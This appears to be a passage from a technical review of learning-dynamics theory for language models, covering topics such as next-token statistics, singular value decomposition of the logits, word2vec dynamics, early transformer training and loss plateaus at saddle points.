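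Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, illustrate it with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". A smaller version has three animals ("dog", "cat", "trout"), three plants ("apple", "tulip", "oak") and sixteen contexts. Any of the animals can follow five of the contexts, any of the plants can follow another five, and each of the remaining six has a different one of the words as its only continuation. The centered matrix contains these columns, among others:

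| Word | An animal context | A plant context | The context for "dog" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| cat, trout | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| apple, tulip, oak | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.17 |

Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of components:

$$\tilde S = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each component combines a pattern over words, $u_k$, with a pattern over contexts, $v_k$. Each pattern has length 1, and the patterns of different components are perpendicular. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the component's strength. In this example the strongest component has $\sigma = 4$. Its word pattern is positive for the three animals and negative for the three plants, and its context pattern separates the contexts in the same way. The other four components have $\sigma = 1$ and distinguish the animals from one another or the plants from one another. In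 Zhao and Thrampoulidis's larger dataset, the strongest component also separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

To connect training to this matrix, Zhao and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared lengths of all the vectors. For a given table of logits $L = WH$, the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the nuclear norm of $L$, the sum of its singular values. Learning the two sets of vectors is therefore exactly equivalent to learning one table of logits with a penalty that favors low rank.

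They then prove what happens as the penalty shrinks to zero, provided the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary. As in Thrampoulidis's theorem for the readout, the logits split into a finite part, which gives the correct log-odds, and a part that grows without limit. The growing part now has the direction of $L^{\mathrm{mm}}$, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that gives all possible next words the same score and puts them at least 1 above the impossible ones. If $L^{\mathrm{mm}} = U \Sigma V^\top$ is its singular value decomposition, the vectors approach the directions

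$$W \propto U\,\Sigma^{1/2} R, \qquad H \propto R^\top \Sigma^{1/2}\, V^\top,$$

where $R$ is an arbitrary rotation. The word and context vectors thus factor $L^{\mathrm{mm}}$, and each component of it becomes a direction that both kinds of vector share.

If two contexts have the same set of possible next words, their vectors end up pointing in the same direction, even if the frequencies of those words differ between the two contexts. This generalizes neural collapse from contexts that share a single next word to contexts that share a set of next words.

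The last step replaces $L^{\mathrm{mm}}$ with $\tilde S$. Zhao and colleagues' proof that the two are equal covers only a symmetric case, where every possible set of $k$ words belongs to exactly one context. For other data, they offer a test that sets all the nonzero singular values of $\tilde S$ to 1 and checks whether every entry for an impossible word is negative. If so, $\tilde S$ is a solution. The example with six words passes, but not all data do, and Zhao and colleagues only conjecture that the geometry is similar in general. They also assume, without proof, that gradient descent without a penalty ends up in the same place as training with a penalty that shrinks to zero. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's introduction therefore overstates the result by describing the role of $\tilde S$ in well-trained models as proved, although a footnote gives the correct scope.

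In the six-word example, the factorization gives "dog" and "cat" a cosine similarity of 0.25, and "dog" and "oak" a similarity of −0.5. For large datasets, Zhao and colleagues use an approximation that saves computation by leaving out a matrix square root. Here it would give 0.7 and −0.8, which ranks the pairs correctly but exaggerates how close or far apart they are.

They tested the predictions on small transformers. One had four layers and a vocabulary of 104 words, and they trained it on about 400 distinct contexts from children's stories until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the entropy. The similarities among its hidden states closely matched both those in the free-vector model and those calculated from the text. For example, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had nearly parallel hidden states. The similarities in a 12-layer model trained on 100 stories also resembled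 those given by the approximation that needs less computation. These experiments are good tests of the theory where its assumptions roughly hold, but the four-layer model had memorized its contexts, since its loss had nearly reached their entropy.

The evidence that the components carry meaning is weaker. In matrices built from stories and Wikipedia text, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single components usually had no clear interpretation. Grouping words by the signs of the strongest four to seven components produced some recognizable categories, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months. But five components allow 32 combinations of signs, and they chose the number of components that gave the most interpretable groups. They found similar groups by decomposing GPT-2's trained readout, but they did not compare the readout with a centered matrix for GPT-2's training text, which would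 have taken a lot of computation to produce.

### Strong components first

The factorization describes the end of training. To describe the path towards it, Zhao and Thrampoulidis use *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which solves the training dynamics of a two-layer linear network with squared error. For the free-vector model, this loss is $\tfrac12 \lVert \tilde S - WH \rVert^2$.

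Suppose the word and context vectors start out aligned with the components of $\tilde S$. Each component then has one strength $a$ in $W$ and another, $b$, in $H$, and gradient flow changes them independently of the other components:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(\sigma - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(\sigma - ab).$$

If $a = b$ at the start, they stay equal. The strength of the component in the logits, $s = ab$, then obeys

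$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(\sigma - s).$$

The factor $s$ makes growth slow at first, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights, which are still tiny. The factor $\sigma - s$ stops the growth once the component matches the data. The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma} \ln \frac{\sigma - s_0}{s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting strength. With $s_0 = 0.01$, the component with $\sigma = 4$ reaches half strength at about 0.75 time units, and those with $\sigma = 1$ at about 2.30:

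| Time | Animals against plants ($\sigma = 4$) | Within animals or plants ($\sigma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

The model has almost finished learning to separate animals from plants before it can distinguish one animal from another. Saxe and colleagues' analysis implies that if the vectors have too few dimensions for all the components, the model learns as many of the strongest components as will fit, because every other selection is unstable. Zhao and Thrampoulidis conjecture that the same holds for language models, whose vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words in the vocabulary.

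Saxe and colleagues' solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal strength. Free context vectors meet this condition if every context has the same weight in the loss. The solution also requires aligned starting weights, but in their simulations small random weights gave similar curves. The restriction to squared error is more serious, because under cross-entropy the softmax couples the components, and no comparable formula is known for the general case.

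Squared error also requires the theorist to choose a target. Zhao and Thrampoulidis use $\tilde S$ because they expect cross-entropy to lead there eventually, but cross-entropy doesn't start by fitting it. When all logits are near zero, every word in a vocabulary of $V$ words has probability $1/V$, so the initial gradient depends on the observed frequencies minus $1/V$. In the six-word example, suppose all contexts are equally common and each animal follows an animal context a third of the time. The relevant singular values are then about 1.63 and 1 instead of 4 and 1. The model still learns the distinction between animals and plants first, but with a much smaller lead.

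Experiments with cross-entropy show the predicted order. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's free-vector model, the components that ended up strongest began to grow earliest. A two-layer transformer trained on the organism sentences learned the broad categories by epoch 20 and finer ones, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. In a later experiment on a synthetic language, semantic structure also appeared before collapse. These results support the predicted order but don't test the formula for the learning times.

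### Predicting word2vec from counts

word2vec, a method that Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns one vector per word by distinguishing pairs of words that occur near each other from random pairs. It has no hidden state that depends on a whole context. But it learns from natural text, and its vectors are known for completing analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" by addition and subtraction. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculate its vectors almost entirely from co-occurrence statistics.

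Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i P_j$ the probability if words were independent. The loss for each pair depends on the dot product $x = w_i \cdot w_j$. Karkada and colleagues replace its logarithms with their second-order approximation around $x = 0$, which, up to constants, gives

$$(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)\,\frac{x^2}{4} - (P_{ij} - P_i P_j)\,x .$$

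This is smallest when the dot product equals

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12 (P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

For two words that occur together twice as often as they would by chance, $M_{ij}$ is 0.67, close to the logarithm of that ratio, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. For words that never occur together, $M_{ij}$ is −2, while the logarithm is minus infinity.

Another simplification is to reweight the pairs so that they all count equally. Training then fits the matrix $M$ by squared error. From small starting weights, the components of $M$ appear one at a time, strongest first, along S-shaped curves like those of Saxe and colleagues. A component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln(\lambda/s_0)$ to appear, in units where the growth rate is $\lambda$. The result requires no assumptions about the text's distribution, although the argument for random starting weights isn't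 fully rigorous. The calculation assumes gradient flow and uses the same vectors for a word and its neighbours, while word2vec normally learns two sets.

These approximations are quite accurate. With 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model answered 65.1 percent of a standard set of analogies correctly, compared with 68.0 percent for word2vec. Factoring $M$ directly, without training, gave 66.3 percent. The logarithmic matrix is the exact optimum of the word2vec loss when the number of dimensions is unlimited, but its best 200-dimensional approximation scored only 8.4 percent. Karkada and colleagues explain that this optimum lies far from where training ends, because the loss is almost flat over a wide region.

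The strongest components corresponded to the common topics of people's names, government and geography. By the hundredth component, no topic was recognizable. Differences such as "went" minus "going" were concentrated in a few strong components, with noise from many weaker ones. As more components appeared, the shared direction first became clearer and then noisier.

$M$ and $\tilde S$ both come from counts, but $M$ measures how much more often than chance two words occur together, while $\tilde S$ records only whether a word ever follows a context. $M$ describes finite training from small weights, and $\tilde S$ describes a limit at which the loss has reached the entropy. The success of $M$ and the failure of the logarithmic matrix suggest that such limits can be a poor guide to models whose training stops earlier. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*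 (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) also uses $M$ to explain circles and lines in the hidden states of language models.

### When a property gets a consistent direction

If "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman", a model represents gender by the same direction in both pairs. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive how such directions form during training. Their simplest case has two shapes and two colours, which give four classes of object. They measure the cosine similarity $\alpha$ between "red square minus red circle" and "blue square minus blue circle". If $\alpha = 1$, shape has the same direction for both colours.

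What spoils the alignment is an interaction component, which separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. Let $\nu$ be its variance divided by the variance of the shape component. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu} .$$

The network is again linear with two layers and squared error, but its inputs have a geometry of their own, described by $\nu_x$, and $\nu_y$ describes the targets. Yang and colleagues assume that the two properties enter symmetrically, so that the components evolve separately, and that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden states, subject to a penalty on its size. With infinite training, the alignment converges to

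$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}} .$$

The alignment is perfect if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction component. If the shape component has the stronger signal overall and the starting weights are small, the alignment rises almost to 1 before falling to its limit. The shape component grows first and the interaction component catches up later, as in Saxe and colleagues' model. Smaller starting weights make the nearly perfect phase last longer, so a training run may end before the decline begins.

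In deeper linear networks, the targets matter more and the inputs less. Small convolutional networks trained to recognize shapes and colours showed the predicted effects of depth and starting weights. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks satisfying the same symmetry, applying either of two types of nonlinearity never strengthens the alignment. They tested a related prediction in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the measured hidden states. The alignment improved for all 18 language pairs tested, such as English and Spanish. This supports the claim about nonlinearities, but a test on a finished model can't show how its directions formed.

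### Contexts that have nothing in common

Yang and colleagues' formula also helps to show the effect of leaving out the network. In the unconstrained features model, the contexts' inputs are all perpendicular to one another, so $\nu_x = 1$. If $\nu_y = 0.25$, the final alignment is then 0.33, but it would be 0.82 if the inputs already reflected the shared property, say with $\nu_x = 0.04$. A transformer has inputs of this kind because contexts that share words start from some of the same embeddings and pass through the same weights.

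Free context vectors can become similar only on the basis of the words that follow their contexts. Most long contexts occur only once, so the theory predicts that the vectors for all those followed by "cup" collapse together, however different the contexts are. The two contexts about pouring tea in the readout section are almost identical, but their vectors would end up apart because one is followed by "cup" and the other by "mug". The model also has no vector for a new context. It therefore can't explain generalization, which depends on the network giving similar hidden states to similar contexts.

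Zhao and Thrampoulidis reply that training on every position in a text partly restores these connections, because the shorter beginnings of each context also have observed continuations. These beginnings add columns to $\tilde S$, but in the free-vector model a context and its own beginning are still separate vectors, related only by their next words.

Removing the network also changes which solutions are easy to reach. The preference for a small nuclear norm comes from treating the entries of every context vector as trainable weights, so moving any of these vectors the same distance requires the same amount of change to the weights. In a transformer, some arrangements of hidden states need only a small change to the weights and others need a large one. Zhao and colleagues saw hidden states grow more slowly in their transformers than in the free-vector model and suspected that the final normalization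 layer was the cause.

Finally, the theory covers only the vectors just before the readout. A transformer may need to store at an early layer that a noun was plural so that it can predict a verb several words later, even if the plural doesn't affect the next word. In the free-vector model, gradient descent does not favor storing such a property, because each context vector affects only its own prediction.

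## The first training steps on natural text

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, include the attention layers that the unconstrained features model leaves out and train them on ordinary text, but their theory covers only the start of training. The weights start close to zero, so the model's predictions are nearly uniform, and one can calculate the first change to each weight matrix by counting words.

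In their model, each token enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else, so the hidden state has as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. Each layer has one attention head with a value matrix and a query-key matrix, which determines the attention scores. The head also adds a learned number to each score, depending on the distance between the two positions. The model has no feed-forward networks or normalization, but is otherwise an ordinary transformer. Gradient descent changes all the matrices at once.

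### Three tables of counts

The results depend on three statistics of the text. Suppose the training text is two sentences, "dogs often bark" and "cats often meow". The model then has four predictions to make: "often" after "dogs", "often" after "cats", "bark" after "dogs often", and "meow" after "cats often".

The bigram table $\bar B$ records what directly follows each word:

$$\bar B_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{V},$$

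where $P(i)$ is the share of predictions in which $i$ is the last word of the context, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ then comes next, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, here 5. "Often" is the last word in half of the predictions, and "bark" follows it half the time, so the entry is $0.25 - 0.10 = 0.15$. The full table is:

| Last word | dogs | cats | often | bark | meow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
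| dogs | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| cats | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| often | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The rows for "bark" and "meow" are zero because nothing follows them. The table compares each frequency with a uniform guess, so common words score highly in most rows. Karkada and colleagues' matrix for word2vec instead compares frequencies with those expected by chance.

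The interchangeability table $\Sigma = \bar B^\top \bar B$ compares the columns of $\bar B$. Two words have a large entry if they tend to follow the same words. "Bark" and "meow" have identical columns, so their entry, 0.0275, equals the entry for "bark" with itself.

The context table $\bar\Phi$ records which words appear anywhere earlier when a given word comes next:

$$\bar\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{m=1}^{t} P(\text{token } t+1 \text{ is } i,\ \text{token } m \text{ is } j) - \mu_j .$$

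$T$ is the number of predictions per sequence, and $\mu_j$ makes each column sum to zero. In the "dogs" entries, the value for "bark" is 0.05 and the value for "meow" is −0.075. This table therefore links "dogs" to "bark" rather than "meow", which $\bar B$ cannot do because both verbs directly follow "often".

Im and colleagues computed the same tables for TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. "Red" scores highly with "ball", "car" and "truck" in $\bar B$, "happy" with "sad", "excited" and "scared" in $\Sigma$, and "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat" in $\bar\Phi$. They selected these examples from the thirty highest-scoring words in each case. The examples describe associations in the stories, and showing that a trained model contains the same ones requires a separate test.

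### Why the readout moves first

When all the weights are zero, every token has probability $1/V$, and the hidden state is the one-hot vector of the last token. The gradient for the readout is the hidden state multiplied by the prediction error, averaged over the text, which equals $-\bar B$. One step of gradient descent therefore makes the readout exactly $\eta\bar B$.

The first step changes only the readout, because the error reaches the value matrix through the readout, which was zero during that step. On the second step the readout is $\eta\bar B$, and the value matrix becomes approximately $\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$. The context table $\bar\Phi$ appears in this expression because a head whose scores are all zero gives every earlier word the same weight. The query-key matrix starts changing one step later, because shifting attention between value vectors that are all zero does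 not change the output.

As long as the predictions stay close to uniform, the error hardly changes, and each step adds another $\eta\bar B$ to the readout. After $t$ steps the readout is $t\eta\bar B$, so the next step adds $t\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$ to the value matrix. Summing these additions gives the factor $s(s-1)/2$ after $s$ steps. The query-key gradient contains both the readout and the value matrix, so it grows roughly like the cube of the number of steps:

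| Weights | First change | Leading term after $s$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | step 1 | $s\eta\,\bar B$ |
| Value matrix | step 2 | $\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\,\eta^2\,\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$ |
| Query-key matrix | step 3 | $\left[3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right]\eta^4\,\bar Q$, or about $\frac{(s\eta)^4}{8}\,\bar Q$ for large $s$ |

$\bar Q$ is a fourth table built from the other three. The numbers for the distances between positions grow at the same rate as the query-key matrix.

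At small initialization, the gradients can be expanded into terms that contain different numbers of the small weight matrices. Terms with more of these matrices are smaller, so the term with the fewest dominates at first. *Context Staircase* (2026) finds the same hierarchy when the token embeddings are trainable and start small, with each higher order adding one more small factor. Late in training, terms of all orders reach the same scale.

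The growth here differs from the S-shaped curves of Saxe and colleagues, where both layers start small and each slows the other's growth. One-hot vectors already have length 1, so the readout changes at full speed from the first step.

The leading terms are the same in every layer because each layer still receives almost exactly the one-hot vectors, and nearly the same error reaches each layer through the running sum. At this stage no layer uses another layer's output, so additional layers only add copies of the first.

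Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, give a separate reason for attention to learn late. They train a one-head model to detect whether a string contains a particular letter. They prove that if attention starts out uniform and takes one gradient step, and the output layer then trains to its optimum, the loss stays above a fixed positive level for at least one choice of letter, whatever the initial output weights. The model learns the task if the output layer takes a step before attention does and then trains to the end.

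Their theorem covers squared error with layers trained one after another, so it shows which training order works but doesn't establish the order in which layers learn when trained together. In their joint training runs, though, the output weights also separated the right letter from the others before attention did.

### What each matrix computes

The readout raises the scores of words that usually follow the last word. The value matrix adds information about earlier words indirectly. Suppose "pond" occurs in the context. The factor $\bar\Phi^\top$ maps "pond" to words that tend to come later, such as "fish", and $\bar B^\top$ maps "fish" to the words that usually come directly before it. The head adds those words to the hidden state, as though one of them had just occurred. The readout then raises the scores of the words that usually follow them, which include "fish" and other words that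 fit in the same position.

Gradient descent updates the query-key matrix using the score gradient from the section on a single attention head, with all attention weights still equal. Up to a constant factor, the entry of $\bar Q$ for a pair of words is the sum of the negative score gradient over all positions where one is the last word and the other occurs in the context, divided by the total number of predictions. The head thus learns to attend from each word to the earlier words whose current value vectors help most in predicting what follows it.

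Those value vectors can be misleading. In the corpus about dogs and cats, the columns of $\bar B$ for "bark" and "meow" are identical, so the readout gives both words the same logit whatever the hidden state is. The value matrix also loses the distinction that $\bar\Phi$ recorded, because it multiplies $\bar\Phi^\top$ by $\bar B^\top$. "Dogs" mainly predicts "often", so its value vector lowers the logit of "bark" relative to the average. The query-key matrix therefore turns attention away from "dogs", the only word in the context that could indicate which verb comes next.

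A one-layer model that starts from exactly zero never leaves this state, because every later gradient step gives "bark" and "meow" the same update. Small random differences in the starting weights would break the tie, but they must first grow, which can cause a plateau in the loss. In real text, almost no two words have identical columns, but words that follow similar words have similar columns, and the early model does poorly at distinguishing them using the wider context.

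### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem bounds the distance between each trained matrix and its leading term, as long as

$$s\eta \le \min\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\ \frac{1}{12L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Im and colleagues tested it with $T = 200$ and $L = 3$, for which the two limits are 0.044 and 0.028. At their smaller learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers five steps. At their larger rate of 0.05, it does not cover even one.

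The formal version in the paper's appendix has the same limit. It also requires sequences of at least 60 tokens, a vocabulary of at least 500, and at most $\sqrt{T}/4$ layers, which allows three here. If the initial weights are random instead of zero, the learning rate must be at least $1/T$, which is exactly 0.005 here, and the standard deviation of those weights must be at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$, far smaller than in ordinary training.

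Even within its range, the theorem establishes less than the formulas suggest. After five steps at the smaller rate, the leading terms and the permitted errors are:

| Weights | Leading term | Permitted error (norm) |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | $0.025\,\bar B$ | 0.0019 |
| Value matrix | $0.00025\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$ | 0.00019 |
| Query-key matrix | $2.2 \times 10^{-8}\,\bar Q$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

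The Frobenius norm of $\bar Q$ is at most 2. The permitted error for the query-key matrix is therefore more than 500 times as large as the leading term, so a matrix of zeros would also satisfy the bound. The same is true at every step the theorem covers if the learning rate is at least $1/T$.

The bound for the value matrix is informative only if $\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$ has a norm above 0.75. In a text whose most common pair of adjacent words makes up 1 percent of all pairs, the norm is at most 0.1. Im and colleagues prove much tighter bounds for the first two steps, which establish the formulas for the readout and the value matrix at those steps. Beyond those steps, and for attention in general, the formulas are supported only by the expansion itself and by experiments.

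### The test on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version of their model on 65,536 stories, using the 3,000 most common words as the vocabulary. Training ran for 100 epochs, or 3,200 steps, with 2,048 stories per batch. They measured the cosine similarity between each trained matrix and its leading term, which they had calculated from the first batch alone.

At the smaller learning rate, the lowest similarity at any checkpoint was 0.9995 for the query-key matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the readout. In a ten-epoch run with a vocabulary of 10,000 word fragments, the minimum was 0.9979. At the larger rate, all similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

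By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 210. The model had learned a good deal but still predicted poorly.

The two runs are less independent than they look because the leading terms depend almost entirely on the number of steps times the learning rate. Training for 100 epochs at the smaller rate therefore corresponds to only ten epochs at the larger one. The product of steps and learning rate reached 16 in one run and 160 in the other. The theorem applies only up to 0.028, so the agreement beyond that point is an empirical finding.

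A plausible reason is that the theorem has to hold for any text, while in natural text the entries of $\bar B$ are small. If the last word makes up 5 percent of the text and a certain word follows it a tenth of the time, the readout's leading term gives that following word a logit of only about 0.08 when the product is 16. The readout alone would thus leave the predictions fairly close to uniform for much longer than the worst case allows.

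Cosine similarity measures only direction, so this test doesn't check how fast each matrix grew. A further experiment bears on the sizes indirectly. In the model with a loss of 5.349, Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time:

| Matrix changed | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.349 |
| Query-key, layers 1 to 3 | 5.350, 5.352, 5.361 |
| Value, layers 1 to 3 | 6.192, 6.526, 6.520 |
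| Readout | 8.287 |

The order agrees with the theory, in which the readout grows fastest and the query-key matrices slowest. Removing the predicted attention pattern from a layer raised the loss by at most 0.012, so the query-key matrices, which the theory matched closely, barely affected the model's predictions. The value matrices had a much larger effect, which suggests that the model mainly used a rough average of the words in its context.

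### From vocabulary-sized matrices to Pythia

Every matrix in this model has one row and one column per token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, more than all the weights in Pythia-1.4B, the language model Im and colleagues examined next. Real models use token vectors with far fewer entries than there are tokens, so the vectors must overlap. If these vectors $x_i$ were fixed and the readout started at zero, one step would give the last token $i$ the logits

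$$\eta \sum_m (x_i \cdot x_m)\,\bar B_m$$

in place of $\eta\bar B_i$, where $\bar B_m$ is the row of the bigram table for token $m$. Each token would then also receive a share of the statistics of every token whose vector overlaps with its own.

The other omissions also matter. Normalization rescales the hidden states, which changes the sizes in the theorem even where the directions stay the same. Feed-forward networks can also store the same statistics. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so in the vocabulary-sized model the readout would record only which word pairs are more common than a uniform guess would predict, not by how much.

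Pythia has all the missing components and was convenient because its developers published many early checkpoints. Its matrices have different dimensions from those in the theory, so Im and colleagues compared covariances, which show how similar the rows for any two tokens are. They gave the model each token on its own and recorded the hidden state after every layer. They then compared the covariance of these hidden states with that of $\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$, which they calculated from 100,000 web texts. For attention, they averaged the query-key products over all the heads in a layer and used the hidden states to convert the result into a table of scores between tokens. They then compared the table's covariance with that of $\bar Q$.

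Early in training, the agreement was strong in all 24 layers for the hidden states and in all but the first layer for attention. It then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. The heads in layer 13 diverged from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24. A second collection of web text gave very similar results. Leaving out a layer's feed-forward output made little difference except in the first layer, where the feed-forward network seems to perform part of the function that the theory assigns to the value matrix.

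This is weaker evidence than the test on stories. Covariances show which tokens resemble one another, but not what the model does with them. The inputs were single tokens, so the hidden states don't show how the model combines the words of a context. Im and colleagues also don't report how high the similarity would be for a simpler statistic, such as word frequency. The published comparison covers steps 1 to 512 of the 143,000 in Pythia's training.

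### Whether the early features last

Im and colleagues focus on early training partly because, they note, many abilities appear early and persist. The predicted structure fades in their own measurements, but the overall similarity could fall even if the model keeps the bigram table, because the model may add so much else.

Larger models also begin with simple statistics. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that language models' predictions correlate with the frequencies of single words very early in training. This is consistent with $\bar B$, in which common words score highly in most rows.

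*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) examines what happens to bigram statistics later in training. Chang and Bergen searched trained models for a small set of weights that predicts the next token from the current one alone when all other weights in the layers are set to zero. They found such subnetworks in every Pythia and GPT-2 model they tested, the largest of which had about a billion weights. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings and readout had losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model.

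These subnetworks were most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigram statistics. With 500,000 weights, their estimated correlation with bigram predictions was 0.949 around step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. A subnetwork can therefore still reproduce the bigram predictions at the end of training, but it needs more weights to match them as closely. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused the original weights for more refined predictions.

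This kind of search can construct a function instead of finding one already in the model, and it had some success even in models with random weights. But removing the subnetworks from fully trained models severely damaged their predictions, so those models rely on the subnetworks' weights.

The subnetworks lie mostly in feed-forward networks, especially the one in the first layer, which Im and colleagues' model lacks. Chang and Bergen kept the embeddings and the readout intact, so their search can't measure how much of the bigram table remains in the readout, where it first appears according to the theory.

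## Plateaus and sudden drops in the training loss

The formulas in the previous section describe a short stretch of training in which the loss falls smoothly. Later, small transformers often make almost no progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. A common explanation for these plateaus is that the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss.

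### How long it takes to leave a saddle

A loss with only two weights can show this behaviour:

$$L(x, y) = \tfrac14\,(1 - x^2)^2 + \tfrac12\, y^2 .$$

At the origin the gradient is zero and the loss is 0.25. Changing $y$ raises the loss, while moving $x$ in either direction lowers it, down to zero at $x = \pm 1$. Gradient flow follows $dx/dt = x - x^3$ and $dy/dt = -y$. From $x = 0.001$ and $y = 1$, it takes this course:

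| Time | $x$ | $y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.135 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.249 |
| 6 | 0.374 | 0.002 | 0.185 |
| 7 | 0.739 | 0.001 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.948 | < 0.001 | 0.003 |

The loss drops as $y$ shrinks, stalls near 0.25, and drops again. Throughout this time $x$ grows steadily, by nearly the same factor in every unit of time until it is large. But while $x$ is small, it lowers the loss by only about $x^2/2$, so its growth barely changes the loss.

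Near the saddle the term $x^3$ is negligible, so $x \approx 0.001\,e^t$. At time 6 this approximation gives 0.403, still close to the true 0.374. In general, if a direction grows at the rate $\mu$, it takes

$$t = \frac{1}{\mu} \ln \frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

to get from a small starting size $\varepsilon$ to a size $r$. In the example, $x$ passes 0.7 at about time 6.9. If it had started at 0.000001, it would have done so at about 13.8. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle therefore only doubles the wait. If $x$ starts at exactly zero, it never leaves, like the zero-initialized model in the previous section that could never tell "bark" from "meow".

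*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any smooth system. The error of the linear approximation is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2 e^{2\mu t}$, so the approximation holds for a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The paper also shows that the path lines up with the fastest-growing direction. Suppose two directions grow at rates 1 and 0.5, and both start at 0.001. When the first reaches 0.1, the second is at 0.01. If both start at 0.000001, the second is only at about 0.0003 when the first reaches 0.1. So with small starting weights, the model leaves the saddle along almost a single direction.

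Saddles like this arise wherever a network multiplies two small weights, because neither weight affects the output while the other is zero. The two-layer linear networks that learn components in order of singular value pass near a series of these saddles, which theorists call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A transformer contains similar products, since it multiplies queries by keys and value vectors by the readout.

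### Focus and dilution in a one-layer transformer

Chen, Lin and colleagues follow a one-layer transformer past several such points while all its weights train together. The training text comes from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. The next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise it is drawn from fixed frequencies $\pi$. One token is frequent, and the others are equally rare.

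The model has embeddings, one attention head and a readout, but no position vectors, separate value matrix or residual connection. The weights start as small random numbers, and the analysis assumes unlimited data and very long contexts.

For example, with three tokens of frequencies 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and $\lambda = 0.5$, a uniform guess has a loss of 1.10. Predicting the frequencies regardless of context gives 0.95, and the best possible predictor, which uses the last token, gives 0.74.

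At the start, attention is uniform and every token gets probability $1/d$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size. The gradient for the product of the embedding and readout matrices is then

$$-\,\pi\,\Big(\pi - \tfrac1d \mathbf{1}\Big)^\top .$$

This is the product of one column and one row, so the weights can grow in only one direction. All the embeddings end up along a single line, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. Chen, Lin and colleagues call this condensation and take the result from an earlier paper by Chen and Luo. In the example, the embeddings and readout grow at a rate of 0.217. The query and key matrices stay almost unchanged because their gradients contain the embeddings, the readout and each other, all of which are still tiny.

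The growth stops when the model predicts the frequencies $\pi$ after every context. With uniform attention, the model's prediction can't depend on which token came last, and its errors cancel when averaged over all last tokens. The embeddings and readout therefore stop changing, but the attention weights are at a saddle. Chen and colleagues give a formula for their growth rate, which is 0.014 in the example, about 15 times slower than in the first stage. At these rates, growing from 0.001 to 1 would take the embeddings about 32 units of time and the query and key matrices about 490. The second rate is proportional to $\lambda$, so attention never grows this way if successive tokens are independent, since the last token then doesn't help predict the next.

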